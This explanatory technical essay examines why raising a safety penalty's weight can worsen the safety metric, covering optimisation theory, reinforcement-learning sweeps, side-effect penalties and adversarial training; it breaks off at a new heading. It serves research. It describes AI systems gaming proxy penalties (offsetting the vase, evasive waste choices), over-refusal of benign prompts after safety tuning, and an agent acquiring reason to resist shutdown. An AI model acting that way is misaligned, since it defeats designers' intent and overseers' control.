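# When a stronger safety penalty makes the safety metric worse

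## What does it mean for a safety penalty to backfire, and what does theory predict?

A safety penalty is a term that developers add to the training objective of a machine-learning model to discourage unsafe behaviour. Training is a search through the model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it responds to any input, for values that make some quantity as small as possible. Without a penalty, that quantity is the task loss, which measures how badly the model does its job. With a penalty, it is a weighted sum:

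L(θ) + λP(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the task loss, and P for the training penalty, a number that the optimiser (the program that carries out the search) computes on training data. The developer chooses the multiplier λ, which sets the penalty strength. Papers also write it as C, β or κ. At λ = 0 the penalty has no influence. At λ = 10, a change that lowers P by one unit is worth making if it raises the task loss by less than ten units.

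The same sum appears throughout the field. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses it as a general template for machine learning, adding a term for feedback from experience to λ times a term that steers the search towards well-behaved solutions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses rewards from which the designer subtracts λ times a measure of how far the agent has disturbed its surroundings. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) calls the scheme fixed weighted-sum penalisation and stresses that λ sets a rate of exchange between task and safety, not a level of safety. Developers can't tell from λ = 5 how many harmful answers the finished model will give, so they usually train several models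 that differ only in λ, called a sweep, and pick one.

Strengthening a safety penalty sometimes makes safety worse, although people usually expect it to improve safety and reduce usefulness. Explaining when this can happen requires being fairly strict about which quantity "safety" refers to.

### The training penalty and the target metric

People usually care about a target metric, H(θ), rather than the training penalty P itself. Evaluators measure H after training. It might be the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers or the number of collisions a robot has, so lower is better. An optimiser may need to compute P, and usually its slope, millions of times, whereas measuring H can involve human raters or people trying to break the model. Training therefore uses P as a stand-in for H, but a model with a lower P can have a higher H.

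Lindner and colleagues give an example in which an AI system runs a chemical plant. The designer rewards production and, to protect the environment, penalises the mass of waste that the plant releases. But some waste is harmless oxygen and some is toxic, and mass does not distinguish them. Some invented numbers show what λ then does. Suppose the system can choose among three options:

| Option | Production | Mass of waste (P) | Toxic waste (H) |
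|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Reaction B | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system maximises production minus λ times the mass of waste. Below λ = 0.2 it picks reaction A. Between 0.2 and 3 it picks reaction B, and above 3 it shuts the plant down. The penalised quantity behaves just as the designer hoped, going from 8 to 3 to 0. Toxic waste goes from 0 to 3 and back to 0. A designer who raised λ from 0.1 to 1 out of caution would have poisoned the river, with no bug anywhere in the training. (The plant is clean at λ = 0.1 only because the most productive reaction happens to be clean. Lindner and colleagues' own point is that no tuning of λ gives a satisfactory answer here: a high value stops the plant and a lower one leaves a risk of toxic releases.)

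Language models show a milder version of the same gap. Some researchers suspect that models comply with harmful requests partly because they are too accommodating. If so, training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, should also strengthen refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 models. In the largest, the intervention cut measured sycophancy by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning but raised refusal of harmful requests by only 2.1%, and in the smallest, refusal fell. Interventions along random directions inside the model could match or beat the gains in refusal, so even those gains are hard to attribute to the drop in sycophancy.

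### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a range of penalty strengths over which raising λ makes the target metric worse. Formally, there are strengths λ₁ < λ₂ such that the model trained at λ₂ has a higher H than the model trained at λ₁. The plant has a reversal between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, even though raising λ to 4 brings toxic waste back to zero. Because a reversal can end before the sweep does, a developer who compares only the two ends of the sweep can miss it.

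The range may also start at λ = 0, in which case the penalised model is less safe than one with no safety training. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, argues that the marginal safety of an intervention can be negative, contrary to the common assumption that more safety training is at worst ineffective. Its only evidence for this is one result from earlier work, on agents deleting accounts, which shows that the effect can occur but gives little indication of how often.

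Two better-known side effects of safety training resemble backfiring but are different. One is lost capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a language model that works through problems in writing before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short, fixed refusals. On 1,000 unseen harmful questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. Average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. The loss of accuracy was severe, but the safety metric improved as intended. Fine-tuning on a second dataset, with long written reasoning before each refusal, lowered accuracy by only about 7 points but left 30.8% of answers harmful.

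*SAVeR²* (2026) has since defined the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training, or zero if performance holds steady or improves. The definition does not include a decline in safety. Huang and colleagues did find more harm after safety training in one comparison, where another model, LIMO32B, went from 29.5% to 30.5% harmful answers after training on the longer refusals. With 1,000 questions, though, a one-point difference is smaller than the sampling error, so it does not establish a reversal.

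The other familiar side effect is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. In an early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into the fine-tuning data of Meta's LLaMA language models. Harmfulness fell as they added examples, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But the model trained with 2,000 examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds in a garden. The problem persists in later models. In one experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training on safety data combined with generic harmless examples protected strongly against harmful prompts but raised the refusal rate on a benchmark of benign prompts from 10% to 67%.

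*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured two failures separately in 21 open-weight language models: how often each model refuses benign prompts, and how often it produces unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Across models the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing 40.70% of benign prompts and complying with 11.70% of toxic ones. A high refusal rate on benign prompts is therefore poor evidence of a low rate of harm, and a developer has to measure both. Because these models differ in data, size and training method, the comparison cannot show what raising λ does to any one of them.

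That advice also applies to capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes from the mixed evidence on such trade-offs that developers should measure safety and usefulness together, and should not assume that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. Another reason to keep the numbers separate is that if a developer includes over-refusal in a single "safety score", the penalty can appear to backfire only because the model refuses more harmless questions, such as ones about gardening.

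### Why perfect training rules out a rise in the penalty

Theory makes a definite prediction about the training penalty, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a developer trains at two strengths, λ₁ < λ₂, and suppose the optimiser succeeds completely both times, finding parameters θ₁ and θ₂ that exactly minimise the objective. Since θ₁ is the best there is at strength λ₁, it does at least as well there as θ₂ would:

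L(θ₁) + λ₁P(θ₁) ≤ L(θ₂) + λ₁P(θ₂)

And since θ₂ is the best there is at strength λ₂:

L(θ₂) + λ₂P(θ₂) ≤ L(θ₁) + λ₂P(θ₁)

Now add the two lines. L(θ₁) and L(θ₂) each appear once on both sides and cancel. After collecting terms, what remains is

(λ₂ − λ₁)P(θ₂) ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁)P(θ₁)

and because λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, P(θ₂) ≤ P(θ₁). Raising the penalty strength can lower the training penalty or leave it where it was. It cannot raise it.

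This is standard material. Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013), in *Lecture 16*, give the proof in notes for an optimisation course, together with its companion, that the task loss can only rise or stay the same. Rearranging the two inequalities gives slightly more:

λ₁[P(θ₁) − P(θ₂)] ≤ L(θ₂) − L(θ₁) ≤ λ₂[P(θ₁) − P(θ₂)]

So the increase in task loss per unit decrease in the penalty lies between λ₁ and λ₂, which is the exact sense in which λ is an exchange rate between the two.

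The proof does not require L or P to be smooth or convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms), which matters because neural network losses are far from convex. Hugh Everett made the general point in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showing that multipliers of this kind work for arbitrary real-valued functions over any set. Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution. Here, that means a model that exactly minimises L + λP also has the lowest task loss of all models whose penalty is no higher than its own. If another model had a lower task loss and no more penalty, its sum would be lower too, so the first model could not have been the minimum. There may be trade-offs that a developer wants and no λ delivers, but among the exact minimisers, a larger λ never gives a higher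 penalty P.

However, the guarantee does not extend to related quantities. *Sparse-QITE* (2026), a paper on quantum simulation, uses the same pair of inequalities to show that an error term plus a small stabilising term can only grow as a penalty gets heavier. It also notes that the error term alone need not behave this way, so a binary search that relies on it needs an extra assumption. Safety training often has several terms as well. If a developer adds a second penalty R at a fixed weight and raises λ, the proof still covers P but not R, which can get worse.

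### What imperfect training allows

No optimiser finds the exact minimum of a large neural network's objective. Fortunately the argument degrades gracefully. Suppose each run ends within δ of the lowest value that the objective can take at its own λ. Each of the two inequalities then holds once one adds δ to its right-hand side, and the same addition gives

P(θ₂) − P(θ₁) ≤ 2δ/(λ₂ − λ₁)

If δ = 0.05 and λ goes from 1 to 2, the penalty can rise by at most 0.1. If λ goes only from 1 to 1.1, the penalty can rise by up to 1.0, which may well be larger than the penalty itself. Theory therefore rules out almost nothing between neighbouring points of a fine sweep, and fluctuations there are to be expected. The bound is much stricter between distant points, provided δ stays the same. From λ = 1 to λ = 10, the penalty can rise by at most about 0.011.

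That proviso is doubtful. When the two runs have different shortfalls δ₁ and δ₂, the bound becomes (δ₁ + δ₂)/(λ₂ − λ₁), and there are good reasons to expect δ₂ to be larger. One is that the objective contains λP, so a run that leaves P too high by a given amount misses the minimum by λ times that amount, other things equal. Another is that a stronger penalty can make the objective harder to minimize. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Jorge Nocedal and Stephen Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, explains that when a penalty squares the violation of a constraint, the objective's curvature grows in proportion to the penalty strength in some directions and stays roughly constant in others. The result is a long valley with steep walls. A step short enough not to bounce off the walls makes hardly any progress along the floor, and many standard algorithms perform poorly.

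The chapter also shows that, as the penalty strength goes to infinity, perfect minimisation leads to a solution that satisfies the constraints. Imperfect minimisation, even when it becomes steadily more accurate, can settle at a point that violates them, where no small change reduces the violation. The textbook's setting is simpler than language model training and its algorithms are mostly different, so the details may not carry over. Still, the result gives a reason to expect trouble at the largest values of λ in a sweep. If δ is 0.05 at λ = 1 but 2 at λ = 10, the permitted rise in P goes from 0.011 to about 0.23.

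The bound also gives a minimum for the combined shortfall when P rises. If a developer sees P rise by 0.3 between λ = 1 and λ = 2, the shortfalls of the two runs must add up to at least 0.3. In at least one run, the optimiser must have missed a better solution that the developer already has from the other run: either the λ = 1 model has the lower sum at λ = 2, or the λ = 2 model has the lower sum at λ = 1.

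### The ways out of the proof

If a heavier penalty made the target metric worse, at least one of the theorem's few assumptions failed. The optimiser fell far short of the minimum, the training penalty differs from the target metric, or the developer changed P itself, whereas the proof changes only the weight that multiplies P.

**The optimiser falls short.** This is the only one of the three that can make the training penalty rise when P is the same function in both runs. A heavy penalty can make the objective so steep that training becomes unstable, or can push a reinforcement learner early on into a narrow set of behaviours that it never explores beyond. Maier and colleagues divide the gap between a trained model and the ideal one into optimisation error, estimation error (from finite data) and approximation error (from a model too small to represent the ideal solution). The proof compares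 only models that the developer could have trained, and it holds for any set of them, so approximation error alone cannot make P rise.

**The training penalty differs from the target metric.** In this case, H can get worse even if the optimiser works perfectly. One cause is evasion, which lowers the penalty without reducing the behaviour it stands for, as when the chemical plant switched to a lighter and deadlier waste. Another is overshoot, which is possible when the target can be missed on either side. Suppose a developer wants a model to behave as if it had never seen certain records, and penalises it for predicting them well. A model that had never seen them would still predict them moderately well, so past some value of λ the trained model is conspicuously bad at predicting them, and this reveals which records they were. A third cause is that P covers only the training data. Ramirez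 and colleagues, who favour explicit constraints over fixed penalties, concede that a requirement that holds on training data may fail on new data under either approach.

There is good evidence that optimising for a proxy can help at first and then do harm. In 2023 work that *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models increasingly hard against a learned score of answer quality. The score kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because a second, fixed model judged "true" quality in place of humans. It also varied the amount of optimisation, whereas a sweep varies λ.

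*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives the general form. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The paper writes the goal as the stand-in plus a discrepancy, and examines the expected goal as the stand-in goes to its extreme. The expected goal also goes to its maximum in the best case, but goes to its minimum in the "strong" case. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Even if they are right, a developer can find it afterwards by measuring H at every λ, though each point requires a training run.

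**The setting changes the penalty.** Many settings described as "more safety" do not multiply a fixed P. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs that a simulated attacker has altered, and the setting is how large an alteration the attacker may make. In refusal training, it is often the number of examples. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varies a safety penalty C in preference training. C multiplies harm in the ideal objective, but it appears inside an exponential in the actual training loss.

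One can rerun the proof for such knobs and see what survives. Write Pₐ and P_b for the penalty at a lower and a higher setting, and θₐ and θ_b for the exact minimisers of L + Pₐ and L + P_b. Adding the two optimality inequalities now gives

P_b(θ_b) − Pₐ(θ_b) ≤ P_b(θₐ) − Pₐ(θₐ)

Only the difference between the two penalties has to fall. For adversarial training, that difference is the extra loss the stronger attack causes beyond the weaker one. If the weaker attack already defeats a model, the stronger one can add little loss, so the model can satisfy the inequality while being worse against both. When safety examples are added and the objective sums the losses, the model is guaranteed to do no worse on the new examples, but it may do worse on the old ones.

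Representational damage, the loss of internal features that the model needs, is not on this list because it works through the other causes. A strong penalty can destroy features early in training that would later have helped with both the task and the penalty, and if the optimiser cannot rebuild them, the run ends far from its minimum. Alternatively, the run can end close to its minimum, with a low penalty on the training data but a poor target metric, because the model has lost whatever allowed it to recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. The table matches each cause to the kinds of training where it can appear.

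| Way out of the proof | What a sweep shows | Kinds of training where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser falls far short of the minimum | The training penalty itself rises, or stalls at a high value | Reinforcement learning with a heavy fixed penalty; adversarial training against attacks too hard for the model to learn from |
| Evasion | The training penalty falls and the behaviour stays or grows | Penalties that come from a detector; adversarial training against a weak simulated attacker |
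| Overshoot | The training penalty keeps falling after the target metric has passed its best value | Unlearning, where the aim is to match a model that never saw the data |
| Failure on new data | The penalty is low on training data and the target metric is poor elsewhere | Refusal tuning; adversarial training; unlearning that testers probe with rephrased questions |
| The knob changes P | Penalty values at different settings are not comparable | Adversarial training with larger permitted alterations; preference training with the safety term inside the loss; refusal tuning with more examples |

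## How can a heavier fixed penalty lead a reinforcement learner to more violations?

A heavy penalty can make the optimiser fail even when the model has a single parameter. Suppose the task loss is L = ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and the penalty is P = ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, minimises L + λP, where λ is the penalty weight, by repeatedly subtracting the slope times a fixed step size from θ. The slope is (1 + λ)θ − 1, so the minimum is at θ = 1/(1 + λ). With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.1(1 + λ).

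Suppose training starts at θ = 1, the best point for the task alone, where P = 0.5. Ten steps later it has got this far:

| λ | Factor per step | P at the exact minimum | P after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 18 | −0.9 | 0.0014 | 0.073 |
| 20 | −1.1 | 0.0011 | 3.2 |

Training is stable only below λ = 19. At λ = 18, each step overshoots the minimum and lands nine-tenths as far away on the other side. At λ = 19, the factor reaches −1 and θ alternates between the same two points forever. At λ = 20, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, and P ends up about six times higher than with no penalty.

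The run at λ = 18 only needs more steps. After fifty, its P is about 0.0017, lower than λ = 9 can reach. The run at λ = 20 gets worse with more steps and needs a smaller step size. Halving the step size raises the limit to λ = 39, and the run at λ = 20 then nearly reaches its minimum within ten steps. A sweep over λ with a fixed step size therefore tests the step size as well as λ. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) gives an example from a small grid world with holes. When the cost of a hole was lower, the penalty strength had to be larger for similar results, and a step size of 0.1 seemed too large to converge or be competitive.

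Developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. Many use gradient clipping, which caps the size of the slope before each step. With a cap of 1, the λ = 20 run above moves from 1 to 0 in ten steps and then alternates indefinitely between 0 and 0.1, on either side of its minimum at 0.048, but P never exceeds 0.005 again. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent slopes were, so multiplying the whole objective by ten hardly changes the step. Both methods prevent most runaways of this kind, but neither restores the balance between the two terms. When λ is very large, the penalty still determines almost the whole direction of the step, and the task has little influence on it.

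Software for safe reinforcement learning often takes a further precaution. Safe Policy Optimization is a collection of such algorithms, and the code in its documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, subtracts λ times the cost signal from the reward signal and then divides the result by 1 + λ. In the one-parameter example, this makes the factor 0.9 at every λ. P after ten steps then falls smoothly from 0.115 at λ = 4 to 0.072 at λ = 20, with no reversal. Simple step-size instability is therefore an unlikely explanation for a reversal in code of this kind.

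### What reinforcement learning adds

A reinforcement learner has a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. With a fixed penalty weight λ, the agent maximises the return minus λ times the total cost. This is the familiar formula, but the agent now has to learn the costs of its actions by trying them.

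The slope itself is uncertain because the optimiser estimates it from a limited number of episodes. If an agent crashes in 1% of episodes, a batch of 100 contains no crash about 37% of the time, and the penalty then gives no direct information about crashes. In the other batches, one or two crashes shift the estimate in proportion to λ, so the variance of that part of the estimate grows with λ². *CSPO* (2026) notes that penalty methods often need large coefficients to enforce a constraint, which can amplify the variance of the gradient and make behaviour overly cautious. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the shifts small but does not make the estimate more accurate, and at λ = 100 the cost estimate gets 99% of the weight, however noisy it is.

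Many algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward or cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience collected by older policies, suffer from biased value estimates. A large λ magnifies the effect of these errors. Suppose the critic underestimates the cost of one manoeuvre by 0.1. That error adds 0.1 to the agent's objective at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 50, possibly more than the reward for the task. The optimiser searches for actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to find those whose cost the critic underestimates. New experience can correct the error, but only if the agent tries those actions.

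A heavier penalty also hurts exploration. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) studied how large the penalty for entering an unsafe state has to be. In their simplest example, each step carries a penalty of 1, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two. If the penalty for the unsafe state is only 1, the best plan is to walk straight into it and finish early. Once that penalty exceeds 2, the best plan is to go to the goal. They prove that such a threshold exists for any task that ends in either a goal or an unsafe state and where the agent's actions make a difference. The threshold depends on how long an episode can last and how much control the agent has. Above it, every optimal policy minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, so raising the penalty further would not lead a perfect learner to more violations.

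Real learners take time to find a safe policy. The same team trained agents to cross a small grid with lava in it, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5 and averaged 70 runs. Small penalties produced unsafe agents, and large ones made training take longer. Heavier penalties did not make the finished agents less safe, but a developer who gives every run the same amount of training will stop the heavily penalised agents earlier in their learning, perhaps before they have found the safe route.

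An agent can also stop attempting the task before it finds that route. Early in training, almost anything it tries incurs a penalty, so if λ is large, standing still scores better than every other policy it has tried. It then collects no experience of doing the task safely, and nothing in its data favours moving again. This usually lowers both the return and the number of violations. Violations rise only where inactivity is dangerous, or where the agent has some other way to stop accumulating penalties.

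If violations can end the episode, a heavier penalty on one quantity can reward a robot for breaking a constraint on another. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), on robots that walk and handle objects, analyses a scheme in which breaking a constraint gives the episode some probability of ending and scales down the reward by the same probability. The designer also subtracts λ times another quantity, such as the power the joints draw. Suppose a step earns 1 unit of task reward and draws 2 units of power. At λ = 0.2 the step is worth 0.6, and a violation loses part of that. At λ = 1 the step is worth −1, so a violation that brings it closer to zero is a gain. Perfect optimisation does not prevent this, because the penalised quantity really does fall. The paper's remedy is to design the reward so that violations can only reduce it. The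 argument is algebraic, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often trained robots act on it.

### Sweeps of a fixed penalty

In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) come closest to describing a reversal. They write that a large penalty is "prone to rapid oscillations and frequent constraint violations", but add in the same sentence that a small penalty always violates the constraint seriously. They are therefore not claiming there that large penalties do worse than small ones.

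Their main test simulated one car following another. The controller earned reward for driving fast and close behind, but had to keep the gap above 2 metres for four seconds with a probability of at least 90% in one version and 99.9% in another. The penalty was proportional to the squared shortfall in that probability. They tried two penalty strengths, 12 and 80, with five runs each. Neither reached the required safety, and the stronger one also made training oscillate. The experiment therefore shows that a heavy penalty can fail to make a controller safe enough, but not that violations rise with the penalty strength λ.

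Peng and colleagues explain the oscillation using an idea from control engineering. Simple step-size instability is a poorer explanation, because these runs used Adam and divided each update by one plus the current weight on safety. A squared penalty pushes the car toward safety in proportion to the shortfall, and the push vanishes as soon as the car is safe enough. The reward then pulls the car closer to the one in front until a shortfall reappears, and a high penalty strength makes the resulting correction large. A heating system that reacts too strongly to small changes in temperature swings in the same way, while one that reacts weakly settles too cold, which corresponds to the steady violation under a small penalty.

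They also varied the penalty strength from 3.75 to 60 in their own method, which combines this penalty with a multiplier adjusted during training. The average probability of staying safe was 91.6% at 30 and 88.2% at 60, but the reported spread at 60 was ±6.6 points, so five runs cannot establish that the true average fell. The growth in the spread, from only ±0.1 points at the lowest strength, is more informative. Someone who trains a single controller at 60 could easily get one well below the 90% requirement, whatever the true average is.

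A small rise in violations does appear in work by Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. Their agent controlled a simplified simulation of a nuclear plant. It had to follow requested changes in power while keeping two temperatures within limits. With λ fixed at five values, they measured the share of time spent in violation and the average size of the violations over 30 test episodes:

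| λ | Share of time in violation | Size of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.98% | 0.6652 |
| 0.2 | 9.23% | 0.2611 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | 0.000051 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | 0.000036 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | 0.000095 |

When λ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, both measures get worse, and so does a combined score of task reward minus violations. This counts as a reversal if it is real. But violations rise only from 7 to about 11 time steps out of 2,250, and Sun and colleagues report one result per λ, with no repeats from different seeds (the random starting points of training). A second run at 0.4 might differ by as much. The fall from 37% to 0.4% is far too large to dismiss as variation between runs, so the sweep is much better evidence that the first increases helped than that the last one hurt.

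Larger and more recent sweeps show little sign of a reversal in average cost. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each, for a total of 2,000 runs. Average cost fell as λ rose in all eight tasks, and return mostly fell with it. But they smoothed the curves, and results varied a lot between seeds, so a narrow reversal could have disappeared. They also rescaled the gradients, so that λ = 0.1 gives the cost about 9% of the weight in each update and λ = 10 gives it about 91%. The sweep therefore covered a sensible range of trade-offs with well-behaved steps, but did not test an unscaled penalty of 1,000.

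*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the usual pattern when a learner trained on a fixed set of recorded data for a task where a drone flies in a circle. Policies tended to ignore the cost when λ was too small and to sacrifice reward when it was too large. The problem it reported with large values was lost reward, not more violations.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, raised the collision penalty for a simulated robot arm that reaches past two pillars it cannot sense. The arm trained with pillars 3 cm in radius and was then tested with thicker ones. At a radius of 4 cm, it reached its goal without a collision 32.9% of the time with a penalty of 0.2, 24.4% with a penalty of 5 and 55.6% with a penalty of 10. The dip at 5 is not good evidence that the heavier penalty hurt, because it rests on ten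 seeds and 24.4% lies inside the confidence interval for the 0.2 penalty (20.7% to 45.0%). At the training radius, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut collisions from 6.5% to 1.0%.

Hao's experiment also shows that tuning λ can be of limited use. A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so an arm that passes a millimetre away is not penalised at any λ. Hao instead left the collision penalty at 0.2 and added a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar. The arm then kept an average clearance of 48 mm, against 17 mm with the fiftyfold collision penalty. Even with 5.5 cm pillars, it succeeded safely 89.4% of the time, against 18.0% with the heaviest collision penalty.

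Violations can get larger when a policy optimises only the safety term. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated human body to walk with little muscular effort. Each violation of a limit, such as the limit on force in a joint, lowered a measure of "survival". In one test, the policy optimised survival alone and ignored effort. Survival stayed about the same (0.683 against 0.691), but the average size of violations rose from 0.082 to 0.111 per step. The test used only three seeds, but the two results are far apart compared with the spread between seeds. Because the comparison changes the objective rather than sweeping λ, it is only an analogy for a very heavy penalty. It suggests that a task term can help safety, perhaps because a body that saves effort also moves more gently.

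Whether violations rise can also depend on how they are counted. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent that adapts to new tasks without further changes to its parameters, and uses a multiplier to steer it away from actions with a high predicted cost. Fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 lowered the return and usually the violation rate. But in one task, where a simulated four-legged robot has to run within a cost budget, switching on a multiplier that adapts during deployment made violations less frequent but larger. The share of episodes over budget fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, while the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23, which works out to about 7 per violating episode before the change and about 12 after. The network predicts only the immediate step's cost, which may be why the agent avoided small costs and ran into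 larger ones, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. Unstable training under a heavy penalty cannot be the reason, because the multiplier acts after training.

### Penalties on side effects

Some penalties target any large change to the surroundings, because a designer cannot list every kind of damage in advance. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that tried a range of settings for such a penalty in SafeLife. SafeLife is a set of grid-world tasks in which patterns of living cells evolve by simple rules, and an agent can easily wreck them by accident.

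In the first task, the agent had to build new patterns without disturbing existing ones. Agents achieved either a moderately high reward or few side effects, never both, and all of them scored lower overall than a dummy agent that does nothing. In the second task, removing patterns, changing the penalty made little difference while it was small. Above about λ = 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and soon afterwards side effects fell to nearly zero because the agent had stopped attempting the task. Weights & Biases reports that both safety and performance suffered between these two points. A heavier penalty may have increased side effects there, with agents too heavily penalised to finish the task but still active enough to do damage. The description would also fit if side effects stayed level while the reward fell.

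In the third task, the agent had to reach an exit through either fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones, where any disturbance soon disappears. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the side effects remained substantial, and the agent did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any setting. This seems to be because the agents had no way to tell the two regions apart, which increasing λ does not change.

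Lindner and colleagues explain why such trade-offs can be so abrupt. The penalty is usually based on how much the world differs from a baseline, such as how it would look had the agent done nothing. In a sensitive environment, even an ordinary movement changes almost everything that follows, and the penalty counts harmless and harmful changes alike. The agent then does nothing unless λ is small, and at a small λ it may cause real damage.

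The same baseline creates a problem called offsetting, in which an agent adds new effects to cancel its earlier ones. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from earlier work, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will smash at the end. The agent earns a reward for lifting it off. But the vase would have smashed if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

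In a made-up example, rescuing the vase earns a reward of 10, each time step with the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of λ, and the effort of putting it back reduces the reward by 2. The agent gets 10 − 20λ if it rescues the vase and keeps it off the belt for the remaining 20 steps, 8 − λ if it puts the vase back after one step, and 0 if it ignores the vase.

| λ | What the agent does | Penalised steps (P) | Vase |
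|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.105 | Lifts the vase and keeps it | 20 | Safe |
| From about 0.105 to 8 | Lifts the vase, then puts it back | 1 | Smashed |
| Above 8 | Ignores the vase | 0 | Smashed |

The penalised quantity falls at every stage, as the theorem requires. But the vase survives only under the lightest penalties, and unlike the chemical plant's toxic waste, the damage persists however large λ gets.

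A newer baseline removes this incentive by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had paused one step earlier. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there adds no further penalty. However, some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in a wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. If the penalty includes delayed effects, the new baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Since the penalty is the same either way, no value of λ makes closing the door worthwhile, and a high enough value keeps the agent at home.

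Another proposal keeps the older baseline and also rewards the agent for as long as the task remains complete, so that the agent would lose reward by undoing it. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that the reward may be large enough to make the agent preserve a finished state despite its side effects. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task also has a reason to resist being switched off.

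All these baselines assume that doing nothing is safe, which is usually true for a cleaning robot. But if an agent steering a car on a motorway lets go of the controls, the car will probably crash. A penalty on departures from that outcome then pushes the agent towards the crash, and the push gets stronger as λ increases.

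## Why can training against stronger attacks destroy robustness?

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the classifier on images that a simulated attacker has altered. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. The target metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly after an attack within the limit. Higher is better, so robust accuracy falls in a reversal.

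The objective nests one search inside another:

min over θ of the average of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

For an image x with the correct label y, the inner search looks for the change δ that raises the loss ℓ most. The outer search then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image. Nobody can find the worst δ exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε, the largest change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. This single step is sure to find the worst δ only if the loss is linear across the whole permitted range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the slope after each one, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. PGD is the stronger attack, but using N steps makes training about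 N times slower (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast Is Better Than Free*).

### Three settings that make training stronger

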